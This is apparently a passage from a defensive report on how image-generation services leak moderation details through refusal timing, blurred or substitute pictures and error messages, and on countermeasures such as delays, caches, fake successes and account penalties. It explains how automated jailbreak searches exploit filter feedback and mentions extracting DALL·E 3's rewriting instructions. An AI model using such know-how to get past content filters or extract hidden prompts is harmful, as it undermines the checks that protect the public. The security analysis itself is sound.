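This is the only one of the researchers' six proposals that they tested, and they tested only whether the curves fitted. For DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 through the API and DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT, they compared the share of replies that had arrived by each moment with the share that the curve predicted. The largest gaps were between 4.5 and 6.3 percentage points, too small to be clear evidence of a mismatch in samples of that size. An attacker with many more measurements might still find a mismatch. The fit also looks better than it is because the researchers chose the curves using the same data. A service could avoid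 the curves by reusing reply times from its own recent logs.

The researchers did not test the delays on a working service to see whether an attacker could still tell early refusals from late ones. That would be a harder test, because the time a picture takes depends on the request. A 90-second wait before the refusal of a small, low-quality draft would look suspicious. The service would need separate timings for different sizes and quality settings, and probably for busy and quiet periods.

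Partial images can also reveal the stage at which a request was refused, because the service has none to send if a filter refuses the prompt before drawing starts. To hide the stage, the service would have to withhold partial images from everyone until the output checker had approved the final picture, which would be too late for them to show progress.

The delays would inconvenience honest users. Someone whose request was wrongly blocked on a service like DALL·E 3 would wait about 12 seconds for an answer that used to take less than five. On OpenAI's newer models, a complex prompt can take two minutes, so a refusal might take that long too. The delays would affect attackers less, because they can leave a program running or use it to send several requests at once.

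The delay would hide at most one bit per refusal about which stage refused the request, assuming there are two stages. If nine refusals in ten come from the early filter, it would hide only 0.47 bits. It would hide nothing from a developer using OpenAI's or Black Forest Labs' API, because those refusals already name the stage. A service would have to remove the stage from its error messages before disguising the timing would be useful.

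### Caching refusals and trimming replies

Villa and colleagues also suggest that the service cache each rejected prompt for a limited time and immediately refuse exact repeats. This would stop attackers from sending one prompt many times to average out random differences in timing, and stop people from resending a borderline prompt until it happened to get through. The service also wouldn't have to run its filters again on the repeats.

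Honest users would lose that second chance as well. If a filter wrongly blocked a prompt, they would have to reword it or wait for the cache entry to expire. Search programs would be less affected, because they change their prompts at almost every step and even a small change would get past an exact-match cache.

A cache shared by all users can also create a new leak, because an unusually fast refusal could reveal that someone else recently sent the same prompt. The service could prevent this by delaying cached refusals in the same way as other early refusals.

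Leaving rewritten prompts out of the reply is not enough to hide them. In ChatGPT, the chat model wrote the new prompt for DALL·E 3 and could still see it afterward, so a user might get the model to repeat it. Villa and colleagues got DALL·E 3's rewriting models to output what appeared to be their instructions, including rules about public figures and copyrighted characters. The API's answers were inconsistent, and the researchers acknowledged that a model could make up such instructions.

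The researchers propose that the service replace the chat model's new prompt with a placeholder in the conversation after the image model has used it. Then even a user who has talked the chat model out of its rules can't get the text, because the model no longer has it. But the model also loses its description of the picture, which it may need when the user asks for changes. The researchers suggest restoring the text temporarily for those requests.

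A simpler fix for the ChatGPT leak was to send the browser only what the page needed to show. Ordinary users would lose nothing, though developers might miss the extra detail when something goes wrong. An attacker could still measure how long the whole reply takes.

Companies that offer several image models also let attackers compare them. When Villa and colleagues sent 84 adversarial prompts to both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, the results differed for 19, so the two models' filters could not have been identical. The researchers recommend using the same filters on every model, old and new. That would remove the differences, but a prompt that got past the filters on one model would then get past them on all the others.

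They tested none of these measures. Their remaining proposal, to translate prompts from less common languages before checking them, would strengthen the filters but would not hide any information from attackers.

### Deliberately wrong verdicts

A service could also make its verdicts unreliable. If it reverses each verdict with probability $e$, an answer carries at most

$$1 - H(e)$$

bits, where $H$ is the entropy formula used earlier for bare verdicts. If the service reverses 10% of its verdicts, $H(0.1)$ is about 0.47, which leaves 0.53 bits. An attacker would then need roughly twice as many queries to learn the same amount. At 25%, the limit falls to 0.19 bits, and the attacker would need about five times as many.

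Changing some of the filter's decisions to mislead attackers would have serious drawbacks. At OpenAI's scale of 4 billion images a week, a service that changed 10% of its "allowed" decisions to "blocked" would refuse about 400 million permitted requests a week. If it also changed 10% of its "blocked" decisions to "allowed", it would release a tenth of the forbidden images its filters had caught, which no service is likely to do on purpose.

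If the service adds only wrongful refusals, the noise hides less. A request that gets through must have passed the filters, so the limit at a 10% rate is about 0.76 bits rather than 0.53. An attacker who has found a working request would still receive the image nine times out of ten.

Repeating a query removes most of the remaining uncertainty. If the service randomly reverses 10% of both approvals and refusals, the majority verdict from five identical queries is wrong 0.9% of the time. If it instead randomly refuses 10% of permitted requests and never approves a forbidden one, a permitted request has a one in a thousand chance of being refused three times in a row.

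The service could prevent this averaging by always giving the same answer to the same prompt. It could store each verdict, or use the prompt's text and a secret key to decide whether to reverse the verdict. But a slightly different prompt would get a fresh answer, which is the same weakness the cache has.

Some services already give unreliable verdicts by accident, as DALL·E 3 did. This randomness made successful prompts less likely to work again, but CRACK still found them.

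### The verdict remains visible

Even if a service gave every refusal the same wording and timing, users would still know whether they had received the picture they asked for, and they can learn from that alone. In *Empty response from Imagen 3 with status 200*, a post on Google's developer forum, ApsidD described a prompt about two presidents meeting that returned a success status but no picture or explanation. A prompt about one president worked, so ApsidD concluded that something in the longer prompt broke the rules. The longer prompt did work on Google's ImageFX website, which suggested that the two products applied different rules.

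ApsidD, an ordinary user trying to fix a problem, formed a theory after a few tries even though the reply was almost completely uninformative. A search program compares attempts in the same way, only faster and more often.

The remedy for Bleichenbacher's attack avoided this problem because someone who sent a badly formatted key never received anything useful. But an image generator has to return something useful whenever it accepts a request. It can send a harmless picture in place of a refusal, but users can see that it isn't what they asked for.

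An opaque refusal can therefore hide the reason for a block and perhaps the stage at which it happened, but the attacker still learns that the request was blocked. The best available estimate of the benefit comes from the test by Yang and colleagues, in which less detailed feedback added about nine queries to the average search. Hiding the reason alone would probably add fewer, though even a few could matter on a service that suspends accounts after a handful of blocked requests.

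### Is this security by obscurity?

Some security researchers criticize opaque filters as "security by obscurity", meaning protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works. Cryptographers have long distrusted this approach. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

The early history of image filters supports the objection. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues examined the filter supplied with Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model. The filter had no proper documentation, so they worked out its design from the source code. It compared each finished picture with 17 sensitive concepts and blocked any picture too close to one of them. It mainly targeted sexual content and often let violent pictures through.

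Not disclosing the filter's design did little to stop attackers, since the researchers could reliably get around the filter by changing the prompt. But the lack of disclosure kept developers who had built the model into their products from properly judging the risks or telling whether they needed stronger filters.

Villa and colleagues similarly criticize DALL·E, arguing that secret filters prevent outside researchers from giving useful advice. They want companies to adopt shared filters that the wider safety community has tested.

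This is a good argument for documenting filters, but a weaker one against short refusals. Most people know how a login page works, but few think it should reveal whether the username or the password was wrong. An image service could likewise publish what its filters cover and how often they fail, while leaving the details out of individual refusals. OpenAI already publishes some of this information in its safety document for Images 2.0.

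A user can replace a leaked password in a minute, but an attacker who learns what a filter blocks can use that knowledge until the company changes the rules or retrains the filter. A service that relies on short refusals therefore still needs a filter that works well against people who understand it.

Attackers can run fully open filters on their own computers and get unlimited feedback without risking an account. TYPO's local filter saved about one query per request even though it was not OpenAI's own, and an exact copy of the target's filter would presumably help more.

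A company can, however, answer most of the objection without releasing the filter itself. Secrecy about the type of filter did little to stop Li and colleagues. Publishing the design and error rates would help developers and outside researchers, and would give attackers much less than a copy of the filter would. Keeping individual refusals short is easier to defend than keeping the design secret, provided that people whose requests are wrongly blocked can find out why in some other way.

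## What does a blurred or replaced image give away?

When an output checker rejects a finished picture, the service can send nothing, a black frame, a blurred copy or a harmless picture in its place.

| Response | What an attacker learns | What an honest user learns |
|---|---|---|
| No picture | That the service blocked the query, and sometimes at which stage | The same |
| Black frame | Usually that the service drew a picture and then blocked it | Little, unless the user knows what a black frame means |
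| Blurred picture | That the service drew a picture and then blocked it, and roughly what the picture showed | That the filter objected, and roughly to what |
| Harmless substitute | That the request failed, but not for certain why | Possibly nothing |

### Which services blur

The checker distributed with Stable Diffusion replaced rejected pictures with a black frame, and some hosted services have done the same. Claid, a photo-editing service, explains in *I received a plain black image as an output* (2024) that a black picture may mean its filter detected unsuitable content. All black frames are identical, so they reveal no more than an error message would. A program can recognise one immediately, but a person who hasn't read the help page may think the service is broken.

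In its own API, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, blurs finished pictures that break its rules and labels them "CONTENT_FILTERED" (*StabilityAI REST API*). A flagged request gets an error instead, so a user who receives a blurred picture knows that the request passed the earlier checks. The reply still includes the seed, a number that fixes the random part of the drawing process, and this makes it easier to compare results. Stability AI could leave the seed out of filtered results without much loss to honest users.

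Stability AI acknowledges on a help page that its filter makes mistakes and promises not to charge for pictures it blurs wrongly. The company can't tell at the time which blurs are mistakes, so it presumably charges for none, and an attacker gets the blurred pictures free. Font Bundles, a small design marketplace, acknowledged in *Navigating AI Image Generators* (2023) that its blur filter sometimes misread creative prompts and that blurred images could cost users credits. Charging for blurred pictures makes an attacker's search more expensive, but it also makes honest users pay for the filter's errors.

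Other services don't blur images. Black Forest Labs returns no image when it flags the output. Amazon Web Services (AWS) also offers a Stability AI model, and its *Stable Image Ultra request and response* lists separate codes for a filtered prompt, uploaded image and output image. The example response for a filtered prompt contains no image.

The evidence is less clear on whether xAI, which runs the Grok Imagine generator, blurs pictures before sending them to the Grok app. Press reports have described blurred pictures in the app but don't establish where the blurring happens, and xAI's *Image Generation* guide (2026) doesn't mention blur. Developers receive a flag showing whether each picture passed moderation, and the guide's sample code checks this flag before printing the picture's web address.

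If the server blurs a forbidden picture, the sharp version never reaches the user's device. But if the app does the blurring, anyone who can inspect the app's traffic can save the original. ChatGPT's rewritten prompts leaked for the same reason, because the server sent them to the app and relied on the app to hide them. Stability AI almost certainly blurs on the server, because its API returns the picture and the verdict together, with no app in between to do the blurring.

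### What survives a blur

The most common kind of blur, called Gaussian, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A width, $\sigma$, sets its strength. If a pattern of stripes repeats every $L$ pixels, the blur leaves it with this fraction of its contrast:

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/L^2}$$

After a Gaussian blur with a $\sigma$ of 10 pixels, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep only 0.7% of their contrast and effectively vanish, while stripes that repeat every 100 pixels keep 82%. In a picture about 1,000 pixels wide, this blur would remove skin texture and small print but leave the layout, the colours and the pose of a large figure.

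Software can sometimes identify what a blur hides from people. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) trained a neural network on photos of 40 people whose faces had been blurred with YouTube's tool. Given new blurred photos, the network named the right person 57.75% of the time, although the researchers could not identify the faces by eye. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time, and a network working with sharp photos was right 95% of the time.

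They also tested pixelation, which divides a picture into squares and fills each one with its average colour. One experiment is closer to an attacker's problem, because the network had to identify which of ten kinds of animal or vehicle each picture showed. With each picture reduced to 16 squares, the network was right 53.95% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With four squares, it was right 31.81% of the time.

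Blur can also be partly reversed. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) took blurred photos of licence plates and searched for a sharp picture that would match each one when blurred in the same way. A plate-reading program read 35% of the characters correctly after a light blur, and 88% once the blur was reversed. With a heavier blur, the figures were 26% and 60%. The program scored 22% on plates reduced to a single flat colour, so 22% is the score when nothing is legible.

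The method recovered nothing from pixelated plates, because many different sharp pictures produce the same few squares. But only a solid black box removes all the information in a picture, and an attacker may not need to restore the picture to recognise what is in it. A classifier that Mahloujifar and colleagues trained on pixelated house numbers identified 55.07% of digits pixelated to 16 squares, compared with 84% of lightly blurred digits and about 20% of digits reduced to one colour.

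These results probably overstate what an attacker could recover from a blurred picture on a hosted service. The researchers who reversed the blur knew its exact settings, but Stability AI's API document doesn't give the strength of the blur the service uses. Reading a digit also means choosing from only ten possibilities, far fewer than for a generated scene.

However, an attacker running a search needs much less than the original picture. A bare verdict carries at most one bit, while 16 full-colour squares can hold up to 384 bits, at 24 bits each. Most of that information is useless to the attacker, but a small part may show whether the search is getting closer.

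Many search programs score each returned picture by how well it matches the request. Black frames give every blocked attempt the same score, but blurred pictures might let a program rank the blocked attempts. A blurred figure in roughly the right pose would suggest that the image model had followed the request and only the output checker had blocked the result, while a blurred landscape would suggest that the rewording had lost the original meaning.

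That is an inference from recognition experiments, none of which involved a search on a hosted generator. The models that score pictures are trained mainly on sharp ones, so their scores for blurred pictures may be unreliable. Yang and colleagues' program MIND did use obscured pictures as feedback, but it put black and blurred ones in the same category, so its results don't show how much more an attacker learns from a blurred picture than from a black one.

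A service that uses blurred images could show everyone the same stock one, which would reveal nothing about the image it rejected. But honest users would lose a useful clue, because a real blur can show them that the filter blocked an ordinary beach scene, which is a good reason to report a mistake or try again.

### Substitutes and softened prompts

A harmless substitute hides the moderation decision because the service appears to have accepted the request. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes three possible results of a query: no picture, an ordinary picture, or a picture that a defence has made safer. A user can't tell whether a defence has changed a picture, so the attack treats both kinds alike and counts a success when the picture is similar enough to the original request.

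Rewriting a prompt can produce a substitute image even when no filter blocks the request. Villa and colleagues measured the effect of rewriting in DALL·E 3. They used OpenAI's moderation service to score the original and rewritten prompts in 11 categories of harm, then combined each set of scores into one measure of toxicity. DALL·E 3 accepted 33 of 42 adversarial prompts in English, and rewriting cut their toxicity by a median of 83.72%.

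The average cut was smaller, at 64.46%, so rewriting reduced toxicity much less in some prompts than in others. The scores also measure the text, not the pictures. A language model can replace crude words with polite ones and still describe a disturbing scene, so an 84% fall in toxicity doesn't mean the pictures were 84% less harmful. Protection also varied by language. Prompts in one less common language produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful pictures as English prompts.

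An attacker can often detect a substitute by comparing the picture with the request. The comparison can mislead, because image models sometimes get harmless requests wrong too. Suppose a service replaces half of an attacker's pictures, and the image model misses the subject in 10% of the rest. Of every 100 queries, 50 then return a substitute and 5 return a wrong picture because of the model's own errors, so a wrong picture is a substitute 91% of the time.

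A softened picture is harder to classify than a completely different one because it may keep the people and setting while leaving out the injury or nudity that broke the rules. An attack program that measures only overall similarity could count it as a success and stop too early. A program that also runs a detector for unsafe content would be harder to fool, and a person would see the difference at once.

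Honest users are easier to mislead because they aren't looking for signs of a filter. A history teacher who asks for a realistic field hospital from the First World War might get clean beds and healthy soldiers. The teacher could blame the wording and keep trying, paying just over $1 for every five pictures at OpenAI's highest listed price for a square GPT Image 2 picture. Or the teacher might not notice the change and show a class the sanitised picture as accurate.

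The service could tell users when it has changed a request, which would spare honest users a good deal of confusion and help an attacker only a little. In the example with 100 queries, an attacker who compares pictures with requests already gets about 0.76 bits per query, and a notice would raise that to 1 bit. A notice that also explained what the service had removed, or included the rewritten prompt, would reveal more.

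### Pretending that an attack worked

A service can also try to convince an attacker that a failed attack has succeeded. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests this on chatbots with a system called ProAct. When a chatbot refuses a request on safety grounds, a second language model writes a fake answer that looks harmful but contains nothing useful, such as harmless text in Morse code. A third model checks whether the fake is convincing and sends it back for improvement if it isn't.

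An automated search needs a way to tell when it has succeeded, and ProAct exploits this by giving fake answers. If a fake answer fools the attacker's scoring program, the search stops with a worthless result. In the best case, ProAct cut an attack's success rate from 94% to zero. Averaged over four attacks and four sets of test requests, the reduction ranged from 11 percentage points on GPT-5-mini, which already resisted most of the attacks, to 61 points on a small Qwen model.

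ProAct was less effective against X-Teaming, an attack that works through a whole conversation. In one test on a Llama model, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 79% to 69%. ProAct's fake answers worked better alongside an ordinary filter. On GPT-4.1-mini, X-Teaming succeeded 8–26% of the time against an output filter alone and 0–2% when Zhao and colleagues added ProAct.

All the attacks in these tests used GPT-4.1-mini to judge their own results. A stronger model might recognise more of the fakes, and attackers who knew about the defence could check apparent successes more carefully.

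*HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a chatbot defence that instead aims to keep attackers busy. Its misleading replies prolong the conversation so that attackers spend more time and computing power. The paper's measure of attackers' resource use rose by 149.16% over the baseline. Longer conversations also cost the service money, because it has to generate the replies.

A service would find it harder to fake a successful attack with pictures than with text. A chatbot can pass off nonsense as encoded instructions, but anyone can see that a harmless picture is harmless. A service might still fool an unattended program by altering a harmless picture so that common detectors rate it as unsafe. That could stop the program's search, but only until the attacker looked at the results or switched to another detector. A fake realistic enough to convince a person might break the service's own rules.

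Honest users whose requests the service wrongly refuses could also get fake answers. With ProAct, they could receive an answer designed to mislead them instead of a frustrating refusal. Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness, but they measured it with a standard test of how well a chatbot follows instructions, which does not focus on legitimate requests that the chatbot refuses.

On a large image service, wrongly flagged honest users could easily outnumber the attackers. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and the filter catches 90% of those but also flags one harmless request in 1,000. Of every 100,000 requests, it would flag 9 malicious ones and about 100 harmless ones. If the service answered every flagged request with a fake image, about 92% of the fakes would go to honest users. A single flagged request therefore makes deception hard to justify, and a service would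 need other evidence, such as a suspicious pattern of requests, before using it.

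## What limits and penalties do services apply to accounts?

A service that decides against deceiving its users can still slow down an account, warn its owner, turn off its image tools or close the account. Flagged queries trigger most of these measures, but a rate limit counts every query, and an identity check takes place before the first one.

| Measure | What triggers it | What the user loses |
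|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Asking for access | Access, until the user proves who they are |
| Rate limit | Any queries, flagged or not | Further queries for a short time |
| Warning | Suspected violations | Nothing yet |
| Temporary block | Flagged queries | The image tools, often for a day |
| Suspension or ban | Repeated or serious violations | The account |
| Linked ban | A ban on one account | The same person's other accounts |
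| Report to authorities | Suspected serious crime | Possibly far more than an account |

A company can skip steps. Someone who threatens violence may lose their account without any earlier warning.

### Rate limits

OpenAI limits how many images a developer can request per minute. For Flare, one of the two models it released in September 2026, the limit rises from 5 a minute in the lowest of five tiers to 250 in the highest, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*. At those rates, the searches described earlier would take at least this long:

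| Search | Queries | At 5 a minute | At 250 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TYPO, average | 2.61 | No delay | No delay |
| MIND, average | 14.33 | 3 minutes | No delay |
| SneakyPrompt, highest average | 39.96 | 8 minutes | No delay |
| Random rewording against three filters | 250 | 50 minutes | 1 minute |
| Collecting PromptTune's examples | 132,000 | 18 days | 9 hours |
| Fooling a classifier that gives only labels | 2.7 million | 375 days | 7.5 days |

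These times are rough estimates, because the searches ran on other models and a refusal issued before an image is generated may not count toward an image limit. Even so, OpenAI's limits would seriously slow the old attacks on classifiers and the mass collection of examples, but they would barely affect a search that rewrites prompts.

OpenAI says its limits are meant to provide fair and reliable access, so it may not have intended them to stop such searches. Accounts also move up the tiers automatically as they send more requests and spend more money, so an attacker who pays for a long search can run it faster.

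A much lower cap would work better against attackers, but it would also block heavy honest users, who make far more queries than most attackers need. At 10 images a day, a search of 40 queries would take four days. But a designer trying out variations of a poster would hit the cap on the first morning, and 10 images would be far too few for the customer who sometimes spent $1,000 a day on DALL·E 3.

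Civitai, a community site where people share image models and share or generate pictures, now shows users their limits. According to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes*, a copy of the site's changelog, a page added in November 2026 lists how much of each limit an account has used, and a banner shows users which limit they have hit and when they can try again. This gives attackers almost no new information, because they could find a rate limit by counting their own queries.

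### Warnings, blocks and bans

OpenAI usually presents a warning as a chance to change course. Its *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists causes including forbidden content, attempts to get around safety filters, and "excessive or abnormal usage patterns". A search program could fit all three. Further violations can lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. OpenAI advises warned users to check their prompts with its free moderation service, which attackers can also use.

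OpenAI can warn users, limit their access or end it, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (updated May 2026). When choosing a penalty, it considers the severity of the violation, any legal requirements and the user's past violations.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes harsher measures. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then review it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. If they find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts and try to detect and stop new ones. It notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The statement explains how OpenAI handles threats of violence in ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what happens to someone who repeatedly tries to generate nude pictures.

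OpenAI's Images 2.0 safety card, like the one for Images 2.5, mentions suspensions only for biological misuse. The model that checks prompts and pictures also passes its findings to the system that looks for such misuse, so a blocked picture can count against an account later, when OpenAI reviews the user's activity as a whole. For other kinds of forbidden picture, OpenAI describes broader monitoring and enforcement but doesn't say how many blocks would lead to a ban.

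Google looks for attempts to circumvent its protections as well as for forbidden content. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company notifies users of confirmed violations, and repeated violations may lead to restrictions on its AI products, the user's Google account or both. Many people keep their email and family photos in that account, so the threat probably deters some who wouldn't mind losing an image generator, but it also makes a mistaken penalty much more serious.

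Luma AI, which offers image and video generation, says in its *Content Moderation Policy* that it will block accounts that "accumulate NSFW moderation triggers". NSFW, short for "not safe for work", usually refers to sexual or gory material. As written, the rule counts what the filter flags, while Google's counts violations that the company has confirmed.

A program can finish a black-box search in minutes, before any human reviewer has looked at the account, so only an automatic count is likely to stop it in time. But an automatic count also includes every false positive. A service could get some of the benefits of both automatic counting and human review by pausing accounts automatically and leaving permanent bans to people.

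Pixa, a photo-editing service, suspends access to its AI generation tools and in most cases restores it automatically after 24 hours, according to its *AI Generation Policy & Suspensions*. The company acknowledges that its filters sometimes flag safe prompts. Under Pixa's *AI generation policy*, severe or repeated cases can lead to limits on the whole account, and attempts to bypass moderation can also trigger enforcement.

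Even a one-day block can slow a search far more than a rate limit does. Suppose a service imposes one after every fifth flagged query. An attacker who makes 40 queries and has half of them flagged would be blocked for four days, whereas OpenAI's lowest rate limit would add eight minutes. An honest user with one mistaken flag a month would be blocked after five months, or never if old flags expired. TYPO's average search would avoid the block because it ends before the fifth query.

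### Why keep the threshold secret?

OpenAI, Google and Luma AI do not state in these policies how many violations lead to a ban. Meta has been more open about Facebook. It said in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) that it would apply more severe penalties at the seventh strike, because nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days.

That figure supports leniency for first offences, but it doesn't show how well warnings work. Some of those users would have stopped anyway, and Meta did not compare them with people who received no warning. Facebook users may also post something forbidden without thinking, whereas a search program testing a filter keeps producing violations until it succeeds or runs out of queries.

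If an image generator copied the seven-strike rule and counted every flag, a program that triggered the filter on half its queries would reach the limit after about 14 queries. An attacker who knew the rule could stop at six flags and switch to another account, or wait for the strikes to expire. This is the main reason to keep the threshold secret.

A service gains less from hiding its ban threshold if the threshold never changes. An attacker can send flagged queries from one account until the service closes it, then stay below that number on the next account.

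A company can make the ban threshold harder to learn by varying it. If every flag carried a 10% chance of a ban, any flag could end the account, and an attacker who triggered 20 would have only a 12% chance of keeping it. But an honest user with two mistaken flags would have a 19% chance of being banned, while a seven-strike rule would not ban them. Weighing severity and past behaviour, as OpenAI does, also makes the outcome harder to predict and is easier to justify than random bans.

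Uncertainty about penalties can change how honest people use a service. In *Civitai restriction highlighter*, a Civitai user who had been restricted twice in a week over prompt wording asked the site to point out the offending words. The user planned to discard any flagged prompt from then on, because trying to find the problem might bring another restriction. A service wants attackers to give up in this way, but this user accepted the blame for the restrictions and wanted to know what to avoid.

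### One account, thousands of users

An image company may not know which user to penalise when requests come through another company's app. The app sends all its users' requests with the same API key, a secret code that identifies the developer's account.

A strike threshold designed for individuals would fail quickly for an app with many users. If 10,000 users each requested 10 pictures a day, the app would send 100,000 requests a day. If the filter wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the app would get 100 flags a day even with no attackers, and would reach a seventh strike in under two hours.

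Civitai is an ordinary example of this arrangement. In September 2026 it added OpenAI's two GPT-Image-2.5 models to its own generator, so users can send requests to those models from their Civitai accounts. Civitai knows which user made each request, but OpenAI has to rely on the information Civitai passes on to tell users apart.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach a disguised identifier for each end user, and suggests creating it by scrambling the person's username or email address into a fixed code. OpenAI can then trace misuse to one user and is less likely to disrupt access for everyone else using the app.

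According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, when OpenAI finds a likely violation, it may first delay the user's answers while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier from its models. Developers whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk levels get an error and a warning email. They lose access to that model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. An attacker's search for a prompt that gets past an image generator's filters could finish thousands of times before that deadline.

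These procedures may not yet apply to most image violations. OpenAI accepts the identifiers with image requests, but it describes the cut-off for GPT-5 and currently restricts individual identifiers for suspicious biological or chemical activity. OpenAI could still use the system to penalise image users separately.

Developers create the identifiers, so an attacker who is also the developer can invent a new one for every query, and OpenAI can then act only against the whole account. Apps that let people try the service without logging in can send a session ID instead, but a blocked visitor can start a new session. OpenAI asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts and suggests that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk.

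A mistaken block is also hard to undo. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so the developer's only practical remedy may be to give the user a new one, which a blocked attacker would also want.

Some requests pass through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. If an app sends no identifier for its users, OpenRouter presents them all to the model's provider as one customer. One user's violation can then affect the whole account, according to OpenRouter's *User tracking*.

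OpenAI also expects developers to enforce their own rules. On child sexual abuse material, its *Build with child safety in mind* advises them to consider permanently banning accounts used to break the rules or try to, and to use email addresses and device IDs to watch for people who return. It also recommends that developers of higher-risk products, including image generators, consider rate limits and account controls that make repeated misuse harder.

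### Proof of identity

A ban works better if the service knows who it has banned. When OpenAI launched its first GPT image model for developers in 2025, it required them to verify their organisations "to reduce abuse", according to its *New GPT Image Model in the API*. For its newer image models, OpenAI says only that developers may need to verify.

The identity check requires a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, one person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block. The rule was looser in April 2025, when Rimjhim Singh reported in *Business Standard* that one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, which would have allowed about four a year.

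Verification makes it harder for a banned customer to return, because they need someone else's ID as well as a new email address. It can't stop a verified customer's first search for a prompt that gets past the filters, and it gives no information about whether a prompt is acceptable. It also burdens honest developers, including those without an accepted document. Developers who fail verification can keep their existing access, but OpenAI does not give extra details about individual decisions.

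### How users can appeal

OpenAI may tell users why it has penalised them and lets them appeal. The May 2026 version of its moderation page directed them to an email address or customer support. An apparently newer version directs them to a form, and OpenAI now mentions separate routes for some cases in the UK, Australia and Brazil. Users can appeal a warning through a link in the warning email.

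Google includes an appeal link in its restriction notices. Luma AI and Pixa take appeals by email, and Pixa asks users which tool they were using and what they were trying to make. A reviewer can use this context, which the filter may never have had, to see that a strange request was innocent.

Civitai introduced a new appeals form in October 2026 and put an appeal box on the screen that banned users see. Users can also appeal decisions about individual images and models. They get a free allowance for these appeals, but the site can charge a fee for some of them. A fee discourages people from contesting every decision, but it also means users may have to pay to correct the site's mistakes.

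An appeal could help an attacker by revealing which request led to a penalty, but appeals are far too slow for a search program to use. OpenAI also warns that abusing the complaints process can itself lead to a penalty. A service can therefore give a detailed explanation on appeal much more safely than in every refusal.

### What the published counts show

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it. *WIRED* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces of content in the first half of that year. In the first half of 2024, OpenAI sent 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces.

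The number of reports rose about 79-fold, but this doesn't mean that attempts rose as much. OpenAI attributed the increase partly to greater capacity to review content, and partly to more users and more products that accept uploaded images. The totals also cover the whole company, so they include material people uploaded to a chatbot as well as image generation requests.

The totals do not show how often the same person tried again, which is their biggest gap as a measure of black-box search. One persistent user could account for many reports. A search that never triggered a filter would not appear, and a search for celebrity nudes or violent pictures of adults would normally fall outside NCMEC's remit.

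Other companies report on their safety work more often. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) lists the image-generation companies Civitai and Invoke among those that report every three months on a shared set of commitments. A more useful statistic for account penalties would be the number of accounts with several flagged queries in a short period, and the share that kept sending them after a warning.

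### What the law requires

China comes closest to prescribing graduated penalties. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including hosted image generators. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must act under the law and its user agreement, and the listed measures are warnings, restricted functions, and suspension or termination of the service. The provider must also keep records and report to the authorities.

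Article 14 does not set a number of strikes. It applies to illegal activity, so a harmless prompt that a filter flags by mistake should not trigger it. A provider that fears punishment for doing too little may still choose to penalise users early.

Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act is narrower. It requires online platforms to suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content", after a warning and for a reasonable period. The platform must consider how many illegal items the user has provided, what share of the user's content they make up, how serious they are and, where possible, what the user intended.

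A private image generator will often fall outside Article 23, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and also spreads it to the public. A site with a public gallery, such as Civitai, fits this definition better, although the Act exempts most small companies from this duty. Article 23 also concerns content that users provide, and a user whose forbidden pictures are all blocked has published nothing, however many times they have tried.

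Where Article 23 applies, a platform's terms must clearly explain its suspension policy, with examples of what it takes into account and how long suspensions last. The platform can probably still keep its exact threshold secret, since the Act requires examples rather than a formula.

The EU has also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make people in photos appear undressed. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It is part of the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the people who supply or use them professionally. The ban doesn't prescribe strikes or suspensions for individual accounts, but it affects account penalties indirectly. A company that wants to show that its image generator isn't a nudification tool has a good reason to remove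 users who repeatedly try to use it as one.

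## How many accounts does it cost to evade the filters?

Banning an account stops an attacker only if a replacement costs more than they are willing to pay. In the cost model of Debenedetti and colleagues, every query has a base cost, and every flagged query has an extra cost, mainly a share of the price of an account. If a service closes an account at the seventh flag and a new account costs $7, each flag costs the attacker $1.

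Researchers had usually compared attacks by total queries alone, as if flagged queries had no consequences. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that attack papers tend to let the attacker probe a system as often as they like, although login pages have long locked people out after a few wrong passwords.

### How many queries get flagged?

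Debenedetti and colleagues ran five existing attacks on an ordinary image classifier and treated each photo's correct label as the forbidden one. In every attack, the classifier flagged at least half of the queries. If a service allowed seven flags per account, each attack would use one account for every seven flagged queries.

| Attack | Limit on the alteration | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts at seven flags each |
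|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Whole photo | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) | 711 |
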